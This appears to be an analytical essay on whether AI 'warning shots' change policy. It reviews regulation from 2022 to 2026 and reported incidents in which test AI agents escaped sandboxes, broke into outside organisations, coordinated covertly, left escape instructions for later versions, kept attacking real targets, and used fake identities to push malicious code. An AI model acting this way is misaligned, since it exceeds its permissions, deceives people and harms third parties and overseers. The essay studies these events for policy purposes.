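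### Whether anyone would recognise the warning

All these replies assume that people will recognize a warning shot when they see one. The essayist Gwern disagrees, arguing in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor, easily fixed bug. People who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are in effect promising only to take it seriously once something convinces them.

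His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Since it obviously couldn't carry out the threats, people found them funny, as they would if a small child threatened to kill them. Microsoft adjusted the system, users made jokes and songs about it, and similar behaviour in later models was no longer news. Gwern compares this to the "normalization of deviance" that precedes many industrial accidents. Staff see a fault, nothing bad follows, and they conclude that it is harmless, and investigators find all the warnings after the accident. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a similar case before the Hugging Face break-in, in which an OpenAI agent left future versions of itself instructions for escaping the company's systems.

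Gwern's definition excludes the kind of disaster Bensinger had in mind, which kills many people and which nobody laughs about. But sceptics may not change their minds much even after such a disaster. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock worked on a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. They said they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage.

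Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The first hospital blames a power cut and the second a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly, and have some idea what to do next. The release of ChatGPT worked as a warning for her because she had spent years thinking about whether computers could master language, and she left her job to campaign. She concludes that how much advocates gain from a warning shot will depend roughly on how much work they have done beforehand.

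The history of nuclear accidents supports her. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states agreed on two treaties on nuclear emergencies within five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts and the trust of both Cold War blocs. The amount of harm matters less than one might expect. A survey by AI Impacts lists the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody, among the events that preceded Europe's turn against genetically modified food. The survey also records no significant policy change after COVID-19, but it cites Soares's essay for this, so it isn't independent support for him.

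Whether officials recognized the warning also matters for Soares's own example, the pandemic. The commenter Fabian Schimpf noted that officials who believed COVID-19 had come from animals had no reason to see it as a warning about laboratories. In that case, they failed to act because they didn't see the problem, and they might still act competently on one they did see. Bensinger gave two good answers. Governments also neglected vaccines, which protect against natural viruses too. And the leap from a possible laboratory leak to a definite one is much smaller than the leap from an early AI accident to the danger of superintelligence. Schimpf's point makes the pandemic weaker evidence of incompetence, but a government that misreads warnings still gives little reason for optimism.

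Soares now gives more weight to preparation. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky repeat the comparison with COVID-19 and still doubt that a shock would make the world act sensibly. They expect any survivable disaster to come from a fairly stupid AI, so companies could argue that the remedy is a smarter one. But they also point out that some American officials wanted to topple Iraq's government before the September 11 attacks and used the attacks to do it. Politicians who were prepared might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. This position is more hopeful than the 2022 essay's because it describes how a warning shot could make a large difference.

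Others have begun to work out how to prepare for a warning shot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs that humans are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. Writers on the forums suggest drafting laws in advance and deciding who will brief officials in the first 72 hours, before the public settles on one explanation. They also recognise that advocates who treat every odd result as a warning may lose credibility before a serious one arrives.

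The most useful proposal may be to ask politicians, military officers and sceptical researchers now which demonstration would convince them that action was needed. This would partly answer Gwern, because people will find it harder to dismiss a demonstration as a minor bug if they named it beforehand. They could still break their word, but what they had said would be publicly known.

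## What governments did about AI after 2022

Governments started to regulate AI between 2022 and 2025, although no AI disaster had happened. In July 2026, companies began to disclose that AI systems under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The US federal government has responded mainly with voluntary promises and draft bills. In his 2022 essay, Soares anticipated this weak response, but not how much governments would do before the break-ins.

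### Acting without a disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight weeks after Soares's post. Within a year, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Two days later, Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counts 28 signatories to the summit's declaration, which focused heavily on safety. Britain and the United States also founded AI safety institutes to test advanced models.

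Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The American delegation went there to promote "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

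Legislation has proved more durable. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, negotiators expanded its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and it came into force in August 2024. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must now assess and reduce serious risks. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so the law is poorly suited to near-misses.

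A popular product and a few worried experts were enough to get governments to pay attention to AI after 2022, without a catastrophe. But measures that depended on one president ended with his presidency, as the earlier gain-of-function policies did. The measures that survived mostly require companies to test their models and disclose what they find. None limits how capable an AI system may become, the limit Soares thinks matters most.

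### The containment incidents of 2026

In a containment incident, an AI system under test acts on outside computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI disclosed the best-known one on 21 July 2026. During tests of hacking ability, its models left an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, took over parts of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were looking for answers to test problems, many of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that should have worked separately also found ways to share information and divide up the work, but none of these actions improved the models' scores.

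An internal team at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised communication and internet use in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed after a partial clean-up. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. This resembles the "normalization of deviance" that Gwern described.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reported three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and for much of the time they mistook real targets for part of the exercise. In the most serious case,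 a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. That model, the oldest of the three, kept going after it recognised that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it warns against concluding much from three cases.

The British government's own testers had a similar problem. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped, and it found no resulting real-world harm. But it had never seen such clear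 signs of autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting. A day later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026).

Nobody died in any of these incidents. They count as warning shots under the looser definitions but fall far below Bensinger's threshold. The months since July are therefore evidence of how governments respond to a near-miss, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a massacre.

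### A warning about what?

Soares called OpenAI's case "a warning shot to not make them smarter" in an Associated Press article by Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*. OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot", for itself and for the world, but concludes that monitoring, alignment and security must keep ahead of the risks, with capabilities slowed "when needed". Soares wants developers to stop making the systems smarter, probably through global collaboration.

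Others found the incident less alarming. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that models able to attack systems can also help defend them. He added that OpenAI needed to raise money, and that investors take its stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that there was cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way", because the AI had done what people told it to and found a hole in a badly built test environment.

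These reactions largely support Gwern's point that people conclude, rather than observe, that an event is a warning shot. Even people who agreed on the label "warning shot" could not agree on what to do. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" on 14 September, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### Government measures before and after the disclosures

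| Date in 2026 | Measure | Binding? | What it changes | Linked to the incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US executive order | No | The government may examine leading models up to 30 days before release | No, it came earlier |
| 12 June | US export controls on Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic withdrew two models until 1 July | No, it came earlier |
| 29 September | White House accord | No | Six companies promise internal controls and outside audits | Yes |
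| September to December | Bills in Congress | Only if enacted | Several would create federal testing, and some would let officials block models | Yes, in part |
| Reported 4 December | Planned European Commission investigations | Yes, under existing law | Could lead to fines or restrictions on sale | Yes |

The most forceful American action came before the public knew of any incident. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well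 it works, because the framework under the order is confidential. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the White House to publish the framework.

Some of Anthropic's breaches had happened by June, but the company did not discover them until late July, so they cannot have prompted the government's order. According to the Associated Press, the order came amid growing concern about what powerful models could do in cyberattacks. So officials were willing to restrict a leading company's products because of what its models might do. This supports LawrenceC's earlier observation that Washington takes AI seriously as a national security matter.

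It also partly fits Bensinger's fear that the strictest rules would fall on the most careful developers. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development.

### The White House accord

Basu describes the accord of 29 September as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself. The text also mentions future "laws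 or regulations", so stricter measures remain possible.

The accord at first had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

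Outside auditors could be useful if they get good access and can publish what they find. But the companies will hire the auditors, and the minimum standards due in January are internal. Two weeks before the accord, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's incidents, to demand that the government set binding standards with mandatory, independent audits.

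### Congress and the European Commission

Interest in AI legislation rose quickly in Congress, but the election calendar then hindered progress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. The bill dates from 2025, so the incidents gave its sponsors a new argument for it. Others wanted a human-operated "kill switch". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were also debating a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest and sought a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a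 vote on his proposal or the competing ones.

On 10 September, a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety seemed perhaps a week from introduction, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). By 29 September, its negotiators, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were saying that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had already signalled that the House would not act before its recess. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill around the end of the month, although two of his other bills passed.

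Warnings from insiders contributed to this activity, as did the incidents. Solender dates several of the new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks, about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. ARI's coalition also cited both whistleblowers and the incidents. Many politicians may not have cared about a break-in at a technology company until insiders explained what it meant.

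Solender also notes that crises often revive cooperation between the parties. The Congress that sat after the COVID-19 outbreak and the attack on the Capitol passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, but it cut Biden's funding for pandemic preparedness. So a crisis can help Congress pass major laws without leading it to pass the one most obviously needed.

Interest in regulating AI survived the election. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three serious proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model's release. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the White House's policy framework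 from earlier in the year proposed no new regulator and a federal law overriding state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. The debate has changed, but one of the three bills is still a discussion draft.

The European Commission needs new legislation less. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Reuters noted that both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legislators had set that date two years earlier, and it fell by coincidence less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.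 The investigations may still fail. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think a research exemption covers this kind of testing.

The European case supports the advice to prepare before a warning shot, because a government that already has a law can investigate within months instead of having to negotiate one first.

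### What the companies did

Several of Soares's critics had expected warning shots to influence companies more than governments, and companies did react faster. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found signs of a breach. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, delayed some training and promised much more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. In August it paused some tests of an unreleased model called Astra.

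In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a release sets a company back in a race, so it is better evidence of changed behaviour than a statement of concern. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short.

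Both companies also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, though it can ask them to delay publication.

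On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The proposal addresses Soares's central concern more directly than the White House accord does, but so far it is only an invitation.

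Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company changed course only after a public embarrassment, and a less visible near-miss might have changed little.

### Soares and MIRI since 2022

MIRI's strategy now depends on governments far more than a reader of Soares's essay would expect. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research the institute was known for. MIRI's main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Soares and Yudkowsky made the same case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

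MIRI can therefore no longer argue that government support was never needed. By the 2022 essay's reasoning, MIRI now has to explain why governments would start to behave more sensibly. Soares and Yudkowsky later answered that politicians who have prepared can use a shock to do what they already wanted.

In July 2026, Soares told the Associated Press that much can change once the national security community notices a serious threat. Asked in effect whether this incident would be enough, he said "Hopefully. I'm not sure", and added that the next one might be. This is close to the hope he criticised in 2022, although he is much less confident in it than his opponents were. A person can also campaign for a treaty they think will probably fail if they see no better option.

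He also said that the United States would have to open talks with China, and that this seemed less outlandish than it had a year earlier. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had warned the week before that AI must be kept from evading human control. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a meeting held the day the interview appeared, described the two countries as moving further apart. In September Trump claimed that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

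### The predictions against the record

Soares's prediction has held up on the narrow question of what follows a near-miss. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Washington's main response was a voluntary accord, Congress had not passed any of the leading bills, and there was no sign of an international limit on AI. The accord is not an adequate response, even on a generous reading. Bensinger's rough estimate that an early warning shot would most likely have no major effect also looks reasonable.

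Four months is a short time, though. President Trump's order against funding dangerous gain-of-function research came more than five years after the pandemic began, so anyone who judged the government's response after four months would have missed it.

The essay was less accurate about what governments would do unprompted. It described officials who ignore an abstract danger, which does not fit the Bletchley summit, the AI Act or the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Soares could rightly reply that all of these fall short of what he meant by sane, but governments that restrict models because of forecasts have done more about the danger than the ones he described.

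Optimists hoped for a strong public backlash, but there is little evidence of one so far. In lc's scenario, Congress created a regulator only after many people had died. Three bills now propose such a regulator without deaths having prompted them, which somewhat supports lc's view.

People who put their hopes in researchers and companies have the best case. A commenter on Soares's post cited a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. By September 2026, employees of two leading labs were warning the public about their own products, and one of those labs had shelved a model for failing its safety tests. Larsen had expected a company to move most of its resources to alignment, and the companies have announced nothing close to that.
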